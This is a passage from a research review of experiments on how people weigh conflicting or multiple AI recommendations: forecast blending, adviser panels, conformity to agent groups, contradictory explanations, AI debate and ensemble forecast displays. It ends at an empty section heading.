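A program could also show a second opinion only some of the time, for example when the first AI's confidence is low, as Lu and colleagues propose. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) offers some support for showing opposing material selectively. Arguments against the AI's answer reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy when users saw them only at moments of high trust. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting it led to worse decisions at moments of high trust than showing none.

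### Combining two forecasts

When the advice is a number, people can compromise between two recommendations. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, studied this with the City Manager Game, which 69 people played as part of a university course. In each round, players forecast a figure such as the number of applications for a city grant, saw one or more recommendations and then made a final forecast. The game attributed one recommendation to an "enterprise AI", described as the city's decision-support system, and another to a "personal AI", described as an outside assistant, but the researchers had set all the recommendations in advance.

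In the two rounds that measured how players weighed both AI recommendations, their final forecasts fitted this average:

final forecast = 0.35 × first forecast + 0.37 × enterprise AI + 0.28 × personal AI

A player who first guessed 400 and then saw 500 from the enterprise AI and 700 from the personal AI would end up at about 521. On average, players used both recommendations but gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. The weights come from all the players' forecasts combined, so they do not show whether individual players compromised or some followed one AI and some the other.

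Later in the game, the researchers made the two AI forecasts diverge on purpose. They placed the enterprise AI's forecast on the opposite side of the true outcome from the personal AI's, at the same distance:

enterprise forecast = 2 × true outcome − personal AI's forecast

If the true outcome was 500 and the personal AI's forecast was 560, the enterprise AI's was 440. A player who ignored her own guess and averaged the two forecasts would have been exactly right every time. In practice, players' final forecasts were off by an average of 24.9, compared with 30.3 in rounds where the enterprise forecast was unadjusted. This difference could easily be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher.

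The players' attachment to their own first forecasts seems to explain most of the remaining error. Using the weights above, Liu and Sinchaisri calculated that this attachment contributed 21.3 on average, and that giving the two AI forecasts unequal weight contributed 5.3. These amounts do not add up to the total because they can partly cancel. Players may have had no reason to suspect that the truth lay exactly halfway between the AI forecasts, since nobody told them how the researchers had set those forecasts.

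Compromise works when the two errors are in opposite directions. If both forecasts are too low, as all eight models' estimates were in Yang and Wang's essay study, the average will also be too low. Compromise would be a mistake for the tenant, because the midpoint between two and four months is three, which neither chatbot gave and which is not the notice period for a sale.

In another part of the game, the personal AI's advice was optional, and players had to type a code within a time limit to see it. They saw the advice in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters, but in only 20% when it had ten characters and the limit was eight seconds. Failed attempts caused part of this drop, and fatigue may have caused some of it, because the harder codes always came later. As in the film-review experiment, people differed widely. Of the 69 players, 20 never saw the optional advice and three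 saw it every time.

The adjusted forecasts also show that AI systems can disagree for reasons other than uncertainty. In Liu and Sinchaisri's theory, an organisation expects its staff to consult a personal AI and can predict the answer they will get. To cancel that influence, it shifts its enterprise system's recommendation in the opposite direction, and by more as more people consult the personal AI. An employee who compares the two recommendations then sees a conflict that the organisation created deliberately, while a colleague who relies on the enterprise system alone gets the distorted figure without seeing any conflict.

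## Panels of three or five AI advisers

If two chatbots give the tenant conflicting answers, a third could break the tie. A panel can therefore give her a majority to follow as well as a warning of uncertainty. To find out whether people benefit from such panels, Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 participants through Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site. In the main study, 260 of them received advice from one, three or five AI advisers.

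Each person judged 50 cases in one of three yes-or-no tasks. Some predicted incomes, some predicted whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, and others predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Each combination of task and panel size had 26 to 32 participants.

The advisers were all decision trees with 70% accuracy, taken from random forests trained on 500 other cases. Tsuchiya and Baba drew one, three or five of them at random for each participant. Participants had to pick out the features that each adviser's explanation mentioned, so they could not skim as easily as the people in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

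### Accuracy by panel size

In two of the tasks, people did better with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Each gain amounts to at most two more correct answers out of 50. Panel size had no significant effect on the reoffending predictions. People with five advisers did not score significantly higher than people with one in any task, although the dating result was close to significant.

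Accepting every verdict from a single adviser would have produced a score of exactly 70%. The typical participant in the dating task scored lower than that, even with a panel of three advisers.

Five advisers may have added so little because they were similar to one another. In the three-adviser income task, participants' final answers matched the majority on 97% of unanimous cases, 73% of split cases and 89% of all cases. These averages imply that the advisers were unanimous on about two-thirds of cases, whereas three independent advisers with 70% accuracy would all agree on only 37%. The implied correlation between two advisers' errors is about 0.47. By Kohli's formula, the three advisers were therefore equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and five such advisers would be equivalent to about 1.7.

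Participants also had little left to gain from the three trees. If the majority was right in 70% of the split cases, always following it would have given about 74% accuracy, almost the same as the participants' average.

### Unanimous votes, lone dissenters and 3 to 2 splits

Participants reacted strongly to how the advisers' votes split. For each split, the table shows how often participants switched to the majority's answer when their own first answer differed from it, and how their confidence changed across all cases with that split. Confidence was measured on a scale from 0 to 6.

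| Vote | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating | Confidence: income | Confidence: reoffending | Confidence: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 84% | 56% | 63% | +0.51 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% | +0.43 | +0.34 | +0.49 |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% | +0.22 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% | −0.62 | −0.41 | −0.14 |

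One dissenter in a panel of three roughly halved switching and lowered confidence in every task. In a panel of five, one dissenter significantly reduced switching only in the reoffending and dating tasks, and did not significantly change confidence in any task. A 3 to 2 split significantly lowered confidence in the income and reoffending tasks.

Accuracy followed a different pattern. Participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones in all three tasks after a 2 to 1 or 4 to 1 vote, but not significantly more accurate in any task after a 3 to 2 vote. Unanimous panels of three improved accuracy in the reoffending and dating tasks but not in the income task, where participants' first answers to the unanimous cases were already good.

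### Caution without better discrimination

The next table shows whether people who switched less after a split were also better at telling right majorities from wrong ones. The first figure in each cell is how often people who began wrong switched to a right majority, and the second is how often people who began right switched to a wrong majority.

| Vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
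| 3 to 0 | 90% / 79% | 54% / 58% | 59% / 68% |
| 2 to 1 | 46% / 40% | 31% / 25% | 37% / 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 99% / 80% | 68% / 42% | 63% / 56% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% / 49% | 35% / 50% | 43% / 38% |
| 3 to 2 | 31% / 32% | 22% / 16% | 24% / 33% |

In the three-adviser income task, people followed the majority less often when the panel was split, whether the majority was right or wrong. They followed wrong majorities 79% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 40% when it was split. For right majorities, the rates were 90% and 46%. The gap between right and wrong majorities was 11 points for unanimous panels and 6 for split ones, so there is no sign that disagreement helped people tell them apart. The other two tasks show no consistent improvement either.

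These figures are averages over participants, with each person counting equally regardless of how many relevant cases they had. Some had none, because it was rare for the majority to be wrong when the participant had started with the right answer. For 4 to 1 votes on reoffending, the 50% figure has a standard deviation of 53 percentage points, which is possible only if ten or fewer of the 27 participants contributed to the average. The 15-point gap in the wrong direction for those votes therefore means little. The evidence is firmer for panels of three, where both rates fell in every task when the panel split.

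Accuracy can rise even if people don't distinguish between cases where the majority is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose a participant's first answer conflicts with the majority on 100 cases, and the majority is right on 60 of them. If she switches on a random 40%, she corrects 24 errors and abandons 16 right answers, for a net gain of 8. She gains because the majority is right more often than she is when they disagree.

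### Why split cases are harder

Tsuchiya and Baba let the panels' votes depend on each profile instead of assigning splits at random, so unanimous and split panels advised people on different kinds of profile. Nearly every tree will predict that a married executive with a master's degree earns more than $50,000 and a teenage cashier earns less. Trees disagree mostly about profiles in between, many of which people also find hard.

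In their first answers about income, before seeing any advice, participants with three advisers were more confident on the cases where their panel would turn out to be unanimous (an average of 3.90) than on the others (3.47). Their first answers about reoffending showed no such difference (3.66 and 3.69).

The difference in difficulty probably does not explain the drop in switching. People who are less sure of their first answer should be more willing to change it, yet participants switched less on the split cases. The accuracy results are harder to interpret, because a panel's advice is less useful on hard cases no matter how its votes are displayed.

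### Confusion or a weak majority?

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement after 3 to 2 splits to confusion from too many conflicting opinions. Another possibility is that a 3 to 2 vote contains little information.

When advisers are independent and each is right 70% of the time, every vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 7/3, and every vote against divides them by the same amount. Opposing votes cancel, so a 3 to 2 majority counts the same as one adviser's vote and has a 70% chance of being right, as does a 2 to 1 majority. A 4 to 1 majority has a 93% chance, and a unanimous panel of five has a 99% chance. Correlated errors would usually make the larger majorities less reliable than this.

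A participant could have gained very little from the 3 to 2 votes. On income, the rates of agreement imply that at most about 12 of the 50 cases split this way. Suppose that a participant's first answer is right 64% of the time, the majority is right 70% of the time, and the two are independent. The participant and the majority would then disagree on about five of the 12 cases, and the majority would be right in 57% of those disagreements. A participant who always switched to the majority's answer would get about 0.7 more cases right, and one who switched 30% of the time, as participants did, would get about 0.2 more right. An experiment with 28 people in this group could easily miss such a small improvement.

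The questionnaire provides little evidence that the panels confused participants. When asked whether the AI support had confused them, participants in the income task gave average ratings of 2.40, 2.41 and 2.43 out of 6 with one, three and five advisers. The differences were not significant in this task or the others. However, participants answered the question only once, at the end, so it could have missed confusion limited to a few cases. Some participants, including one with three advisers, did write that disagreement had confused them.

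The best evidence for confusion is that people switched less after 3 to 2 votes than after 2 to 1 votes in all three tasks, although the two majorities would be equally reliable if the advisers were independent. But different people saw the panels of three and five, and the cases that split a panel 3 to 2 may have been harder. The weakness of the majority explains most of the results without assuming that anyone was confused.

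The explanation matters for design. If people are confused, a clearer layout or a summary of the arguments might help them. If the majority is barely more accurate than chance, the user needs a better source, because no layout can make the majority more reliable.

### Evidence or social pressure

People may follow a majority because they take it as evidence or because they feel pressure to fit in. In an experiment published in 1956, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people easy visual questions after their peers had all given the same wrong answer. On average, participants went along with the group in 37% of trials.

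Lee and Lee (2026) note in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* that the pressure to conform in Asch's studies weakened when even one other person sided with the participant. Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks had yes-or-no answers, so a lone dissenter always sided with any participant who disagreed with the majority. The drop in switching could therefore reflect reduced pressure or a sensible response to weaker evidence.

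Tsuchiya and Baba argue that both contributed. Some participants wrote that they felt obliged to go along with the majority, and another described "thinking in terms of majority voting". But participants reported little pressure, with group averages between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6. Reported pressure was significantly correlated with switching in only one of the nine groups, the one with five advisers on the reoffending task.

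In a second study, with 88 new participants, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone. This did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed the majority. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one robot version of Asch's experiment that found significant conformity and another that did not. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reviews similar work and concludes that machines reliably influence people as sources of information, especially on difficult tasks, but create social pressure only under some conditions.

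### Facts and opinions

Groups of AI agents can also pressure people on questions with no right answer. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. In each discussion, the agents all took the same side. Every group saw the same arguments, so the extra agents added no new reasons.

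When the agents opposed the participant's view, people with three agents moved towards the agents' view by 0.51 points on a six-point scale, while people with one agent moved away from it by 0.16. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. But people felt more pressure from a group than from one agent, and the share who described this pressure in their own words rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. One participant compared the agents to a high-school clique.

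Participants did not report that larger groups influenced them more as a source of information. Song and colleagues suggest that people regard several agents as one system repeating itself, which would have been reasonable here because the extra agents added nothing new. Tsuchiya and Baba present their results as a counterexample, because some of their participants treated agreement as a sign that an answer was right. Their advisers were separate models that made different errors, and their questions had right answers, so agreement among a majority was some evidence that an answer was correct.

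It is unclear how a group's influence grows with its size. Song and colleagues suggest, without having tested it directly, that five opposing agents pushed too hard and provoked resistance. In *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), five agents changed people's opinions of two paintings significantly more than one did.

Lee and Lee compared factual and value questions by having 127 participants each discuss a factual statement, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and a value statement, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip. They assigned three GPT-4o agents to support or oppose each participant's initial opinion. In one condition, all three agents opposed it. In another, one opposed it and two supported it. In a third, one opposed it at first and the other two changed sides later. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 at the start and after each of four rounds.

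The table gives the average changes implied by Lee and Lee's statistical model over the four rounds. Total movement counts shifts in either direction, while net movement is the shifts against the person's first opinion minus the shifts that strengthened it.

| Agents opposing the participant | Total movement, facts | Net movement towards opponents, facts | Changed sides at least once, facts | Total movement, values |
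|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three throughout | 31 | 12 | 46% | 11 |
| One throughout | 24 | 13 | 26% | 11 |
| One, growing to three | 18 | 3 | 37% | 11 |

People's opinions moved much more on facts than on values, and the number of opposing agents mattered only on facts. By the last two rounds, total movement was significantly greater when all three agents opposed a person than when only one did. But net movement was about the same, and the differences in how many people changed sides could be due to chance. Some of the extra movement came from people who became more committed to their first opinion when all three agents opposed it.

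Lee and Lee's measures do not show whether people ended up closer to the truth. The agents' positions depended on the participant's beliefs, not on the facts, so their votes were no evidence of what was true, although their arguments may have been useful. Some participants noticed something was wrong, and one wrote that the agreement "looked coordinated or scripted".

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter account of the same experiment, concludes that a unanimous majority inflates confidence. The full results are less clear. In the middle rounds, unanimous opposition changed people's confidence more than a lone opponent did, but only when increases and decreases both counted as change. Confidence did not rise significantly more under unanimous opposition than in the other conditions. The clearest increase came when the agents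 changed sides one by one, which left people more confident at the end than those who faced a lone opponent throughout. Some participants took the growing agreement as a sign that evidence was building up, while others suspected that the agents were merely following one another.

The contrast between facts and values may not be specific to AI. In *Conforming to AI vs. humans* (Lee, Oh and Jeong, 2026), 354 people received opinions from either an AI or other humans on objective and subjective questions. The difference between how much people conformed to the AI and to humans did not depend significantly on the type of question.

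## Reading conflicting answers and the reasons given for them

The advisers in the panel experiments voted with little accompanying text. The tenant's two chatbots would each write several paragraphs, so she could compare their reasons as well as their answers. She might learn from the reasons which notice period is right, but a well-written case for the wrong one could mislead her.

### Two or three passages on the same question

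Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, studied what people make of several AI-written passages that may conflict. They first collected 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers to questions about common misconceptions, and sorted the differences into five types:

- main answer: the passages give different answers, with different supporting details
- detail volume: the answer is the same, but one passage has more supporting details
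- detail content: the answer and the number of details are the same, but the details differ
- detail expansion: the answer and the details are the same, but one passage elaborates on some of them
- paraphrasing: the content is the same and only the wording differs

Paraphrasing was the most common type of difference. The researchers expected differences in the main answer to affect people's view of the AI most, so they designed the main experiment around these two types.

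In this experiment, researchers asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer was the United Kingdom, which only about 20% of people in a pilot knew or guessed. Participants gave their own answer, then read one to three passages and answered three comprehension questions. Some passages named the UK and others named Germany. The researchers tested every combination in every order, with 18 people for each.

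Conflict between the AI's passages lowered people's rating of its capacity by 0.16 standard deviations, after statistical controls. One participant wrote that they couldn't trust the AI "to give you a real answer", while another thought its reasoning seemed sound even though the answers differed.

The evidence that conflict improves comprehension is weaker. On average, people who read conflicting passages scored about the same as people who read consistent ones. Lee and colleagues found a gain of 0.13 standard deviations only after controlling for other features of the passages, such as how many were correct. When they analysed the two-passage and three-passage groups separately, the gain was significant only in the two-passage group.

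Even the two-passage result is doubtful. Two passages conflict exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, and the analysis, as the paper describes it, included a separate control for that situation. It therefore could not separate the effect of conflict from that of having one right passage out of two. Sets of three allow a better test, because when most of the passages are right, the remaining one can either agree or conflict with them. Conflict had no significant effect in those sets. The comprehension score also partly measured whether people ended up with the true answer, so someone who perfectly understood an incorrect passage about Germany would still lose a mark for naming Germany.

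The researchers also resampled their data to imitate AI models of different accuracy. Two passages improved comprehension at every accuracy level from 50% to 98%, while three generally made it worse. The researchers suggest that people given three passages had too much to read, so they skimmed and went with the majority. They recommend showing two answers unless the model is right more than 90% of the time, when one should be enough. But in their simulation, the benefit of a second passage grew as accuracy rose.

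### Who changed their answer

The clearest results concern people whose first answer differed from the one in the passages, or in most of them.

| Passages | Began wrong, switched to the right answer | Began right, switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agree | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agree | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three that split 2 to 1 | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

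When the passages agreed, 95% of people followed them, whether the passages were right or wrong. When one of three passages disagreed with the other two, 71% of people followed the majority if it was right and 69% if it was wrong. The dissenting passage made people more cautious, but it did not help them tell a right majority from a wrong one. However, only 16 people faced a wrong majority, so the true figure for that group could be anywhere from about 45% to 85%. Tsuchiya and Baba's panels produced much the same pattern.

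Some participants counted how many passages gave each answer. One was confident in the wrong answer because Germany "came out twice out of the three passages". That was poor evidence, since the passages naming Germany were paraphrases of a single text. Others picked the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that matched what they already believed. Goldman treats polish as a weak sign of expertise, and language models can make a wrong answer sound polished as easily as a right one.

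These results come from a single trivia question, and participants knew that one AI assistant, "Infomigo", had written every passage. A conflict therefore reflected badly on the whole system. Someone comparing ChatGPT with Gemini could instead blame one and keep trusting the other, but the experiment did not test this.

### An explanation that contradicts its own answer

A single response can also contradict itself. If a chatbot gives an answer and then makes a claim that rules it out, at least one of the two is wrong, just as when two chatbots contradict each other.

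Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, examined whether people notice. In their experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight hard factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant that answered half of them correctly. The researchers prepared its responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Some contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, three clickable sources or both.

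| Theta's response | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which users cannot always count on.

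Of the 12 explanations that defended a wrong answer, three contradicted it. For example, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent with the answer, 69.7% when it contradicted the answer, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation.

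Part of this difference may come from the questions, because the contradictions arose by chance on three of them and the researchers did not create consistent versions for comparison. In this small set, checking for internal contradictions would have caught a quarter of the errors with no false alarms, since none of the 12 explanations for right answers contained one.

That rate may not hold for ordinary mistakes. To get the wrong explanations, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. They found these explanations similar to the ones it gave when they simply asked the question. Still, a model that has to defend a wrong answer may include correct figures that undermine it, whereas a model with the wrong figures could give a consistent explanation.

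Explanations do not always increase over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that picked out parts of the evidence and related them to an AI system's verdict on a claim. People who saw these explanations did not follow wrong advice more often than people who saw none. The paper suggests that readers could notice flaws when they could see the evidence.

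### An opposing explanation from a second model

If one explanation tends to persuade people, a second model's argument for the opposite answer might restore some doubt. Reingold and colleagues call such an argument a dissenting explanation. They asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or came from paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. An AI model also judged each review and got 8 wrong.

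The researchers divided participants into four groups of about 45. One group saw only the model's verdict, and another also saw highlighted words in the review that supported it. A third group saw the same verdict and highlighted words, followed by a second model's opposite verdict with its own highlighted words. The last group saw one model's verdict with its evidence on both sides.

People who saw the dissenting explanation followed wrong verdicts significantly less often than those who saw only the supporting one, and accuracy did not fall significantly. They also did so less often than the group that saw one model's evidence on both sides. More information alone therefore does not seem to explain the effect, and the opposing verdict from another model also mattered.

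Although accuracy was stable, people may have followed right verdicts less often than before. The model was right on 12 reviews and wrong on 8, so if accuracy stayed exactly the same, every 3-point fall in over-reliance came with a 2-point rise in under-reliance. People would then have been slightly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

A comparison group of 45 people with no AI help was right 61% of the time, and none of the four groups with AI differed significantly from it. The researchers also measured how closely people's answers matched the model's, using an agreement score that corrects for chance. People without AI help scored 0.12, since they sometimes noticed the same clues as the model. Seeing a supporting explanation raised the score to 0.34, but people who also saw the dissenting explanation scored about the same as those without AI help. The two explanations seem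 to have cancelled each other out and left people to rely on their own judgement.

This didn't lower their accuracy because the model was right on only 60% of these reviews, about as often as they were. Across the whole data set, the model was right about 87% of the time, while unaided people in earlier research were right about 62% of the time. With a gap that large, relying on one's own judgement would be a bad strategy. It would also be of little use to the tenant, who doesn't know enough about notice periods to judge.

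The model did badly here because the researchers took all 20 reviews from the 10% of test reviews on which the two models disagreed. Participants never saw the models agree, so they could not use disagreement to identify which reviews needed more care. The study therefore tests whether an opposing argument helps once two models disagree, but it does not test whether disagreement is useful as a selective warning.

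### Other attempts to show both sides

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a similar trade-off with written arguments. ChatGPT wrote one explanation of why a claim was true and another of why it was false. Seeing both made people more accurate when a single explanation would have been wrong, and somewhat less accurate when it would have been right. According to Kim and colleagues, the study had only 16 participants per condition.

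When people chose correctly between the two explanations, they often wrote that the correct explanation was more thorough or that the wrong one contained errors. Sometimes the choice was easier because both explanations reached the same verdict, even though ChatGPT had instructions to argue for opposite ones. Users comparing two independent chatbots that disagree would not have that clue.

Comparing an AI's choice with an alternative does not reduce over-reliance if the AI always argues for its own choice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compared the AI's suggestion with another option, such as one a person was likely to choose. People followed wrong suggestions about as often as they did with ordinary one-sided explanations. When the explanation came after a person's own decision, it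 told them why their choice was worse than the AI's, which may have made it more persuasive. Asking one chatbot to explain why a rival's answer is wrong could have the same effect, since nobody defends the rival's answer.

### Judging a debate between two AI systems

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems defend opposite answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a person decides which answer is right. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend convincingly than to refute.

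Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether a debate between AIs helps people choose the right answer to questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The AI debaters could read and quote the stories, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. The human judges chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single AI adviser that defended the wrong answer half the time, and 88% after a debate. These judges were more careful than most users, since the researchers had trained 30 people and kept the best 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

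Two later studies are closer to the tenant's situation, because people judged claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true, citing reference sources, and the judges could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after them. With a single adviser, again wrong about half the time, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

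The paper describes the benefit as greatest for people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debates than after single advisers. About half of that gap exists because the single advisers made them less accurate. The debates raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used newer models and unfamiliar topics in science and technology. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only supported research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words, without access to any special source. Among 92 people who each judged one debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

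The improvement in this study looks larger than it is, because the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final accuracy was not clearly above 50%, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The changes of mind are more informative, and the table gives their rates, calculated from the two papers' figures.

| Topic and format | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
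|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19, one adviser | 46% | 31% |
| Science and technology, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Science and technology, one adviser | 41% | 44% |

After debates, people who began with a wrong answer were about three times as likely to change their minds as people who began with a right one. If the arguments had favoured neither side, both groups would have changed their minds equally often. This difference is better evidence that people could tell right answers from wrong ones than anything in the experiments with panels or second opinions. Debates corrected no more wrong answers than single advisers did, but they helped because far fewer people gave up right answers.

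Debates also had a better effect on confidence than a single adviser did. In the study by Carro and colleagues, a single adviser raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making people more accurate, while a debate raised it from 58 to 68. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 74% of those with a confidence of 75 or more were right, compared with 61% overall.

### When reading both sides is worthwhile

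Single advisers did badly in these studies partly because the researchers had them defend the wrong answer about half the time. Ordinary chatbots are right more often than that on most questions. Judging from the figures in Rahman and colleagues, people ended up right 84% of the time after hearing an adviser who was right, and 37% after hearing one who was wrong. If people reacted the same way to more reliable advisers, an adviser who was right on more than about 70% of claims would have left them right more often than a debate did.

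This changes when two equally accurate chatbots disagree on a question with two possible answers, because each then has only an even chance of being right. A person who reads only one of the answers is in the same position as someone whose adviser is wrong half the time. The debate results therefore support reading both chatbots' arguments when they disagree, but not arranging a debate on every question.

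People with no strong view may benefit most. Among people who judged COVID-19 claims with an initial confidence of 40 or less out of 100, final accuracy was 77% with debates and 56% with single advisers. The tenant would belong in this group. But the percentages are consistent with only about 30 debates, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Does the better argument win?

A debate is useful only if the right side has an advantage that the judge can recognise. Khan and colleagues looked for such an advantage by making the debaters more persuasive. They had each model write up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges chose the right answer more often as the debaters became more persuasive. Both sides improved, but the one defending the right answer improved more. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made the judges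 less accurate, because nobody challenged the wrong arguments.

The side arguing for the right answer may have gained more partly because it had better quotations. The three studies of human judges fit this explanation. People reached 88% accuracy when a program had checked the quotations, 70% when the debaters cited reference sources, and 58% when the debaters had no special source. The questions, judges and models also differed between the studies, so the quality of the evidence can explain only part of this ranking. Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier debate experiments and report mixed results when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, which is also consistent with this explanation.

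Good evidence may make the arguments unnecessary. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* found that people who saw both retrieved passages and an AI explanation did not do significantly better than people who saw only the passages.

Good writing is a less reliable guide. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compared models' arguments for positions they already favoured with their arguments for positions they did not. The models were more persuasive when defending their own positions, but their arguments for the other side tended to be rated higher for quality in direct comparisons.

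That finding suggests that arranged debates may be easier to judge than real conflicts between chatbots. In an arranged debate, one model has to defend a false answer, often against its own knowledge, which may weaken its case. The tenant's chatbots would each defend the answer it gave without being assigned a side, so the wrong one's case could be just as persuasive as the other's.

The order in which people read the answers can also matter. In the same study, the second speaker had an advantage when the debaters took turns. In the Nobel experiment, by contrast, people did worse on the main question when the first passage they read was wrong. In the studies by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither had the last word, but this safeguard is missing when a user opens one chatbot after another.

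All three debate studies also guaranteed that one side was right. If one of the tenant's chatbots answered two months and the other three, and both were wrong, a debate could expose the weaknesses in both answers, but a judge who had to pick a winner would still choose a wrong notice period.

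## Showing the spread of an ensemble

The tenant reads each chatbot's answer separately, but a forecaster with dozens of model runs usually combines them in one display. It might be a range, a set of lines on a chart, a count such as "7 of 10 models" or a single confidence figure. Most experiments on how people read such displays used hurricane, weather or epidemic forecasts, many of which come from physical or statistical models rather than AI. The results carry over to AI ensembles only if people read a display the same way whatever kind of model produced it.

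### One set of forecasts in five forms

Suppose ten models forecast how high a river will rise tonight in a town that floods at 4 metres. Their forecasts, in metres, are 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 4.3, 4.4 and 4.7.

| Display | What a resident sees | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.5 m | The risk of a flood, and that no forecast is close to 3.5 m |
| Range | 2.9 to 4.7 m | The gap between 3.3 and 4.3 m, and that most forecasts are low |
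| Separate lines | Seven lines ending low, three high | Which models share data or assumptions |
| Frequency | 3 of 10 models forecast a flood | How deep the flood would be |
| Confidence figure | 70% confident of no flood | That the figure is only a count of models |

The last two rows contain the same count, but "70%" looks like a probability and may not be calibrated. A range is also of little use to the resident unless they know what share of the forecasts it covers. Leaving out the highest and lowest forecasts would narrow this one to between 3.0 and 4.4 metres.

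### Hurricane cones and separate tracks

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a "cone of uncertainty", which widens along the storm's forecast path because forecasts further ahead are less certain. The storm's centre should stay inside the cone about two-thirds of the time. Many people wrongly think the cone's width depends on the size of the storm.

*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) compared the cone with a set of lines, each showing a possible track. In the first experiment, 179 students at the University of Utah estimated how large or how strong a hurricane would be when it reached an oil rig. On a nine-step scale, estimates at the centre of the forecast were higher with the cone than with the lines, by 0.69 steps for size and 0.85 steps for wind speed. Afterwards, 70% of those who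 had seen the cone agreed that the display showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39% of those who had seen the lines.

Separate lines caused a different mistake, in which people often expected more damage at a place because a line crossed it. In the second experiment, 43 students chose which of two rigs, about 100 km apart, would suffer more damage. The rig nearer the centre of the forecast was always the better choice. Students picked the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials (44%) when it lay on a line, but in only 12 of 688 when the nearer rig did. A third experiment, which allowed people to answer "equal damage", had a similar result. The lines are only a sample of possible tracks, and another sample would have put them in different places, so the useful information is how densely they cover an area.

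People also focus on a single forecast when they see only a few. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, ran two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye, but others picked one and ignored the rest. Some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed.

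### How many epidemic forecasts to show

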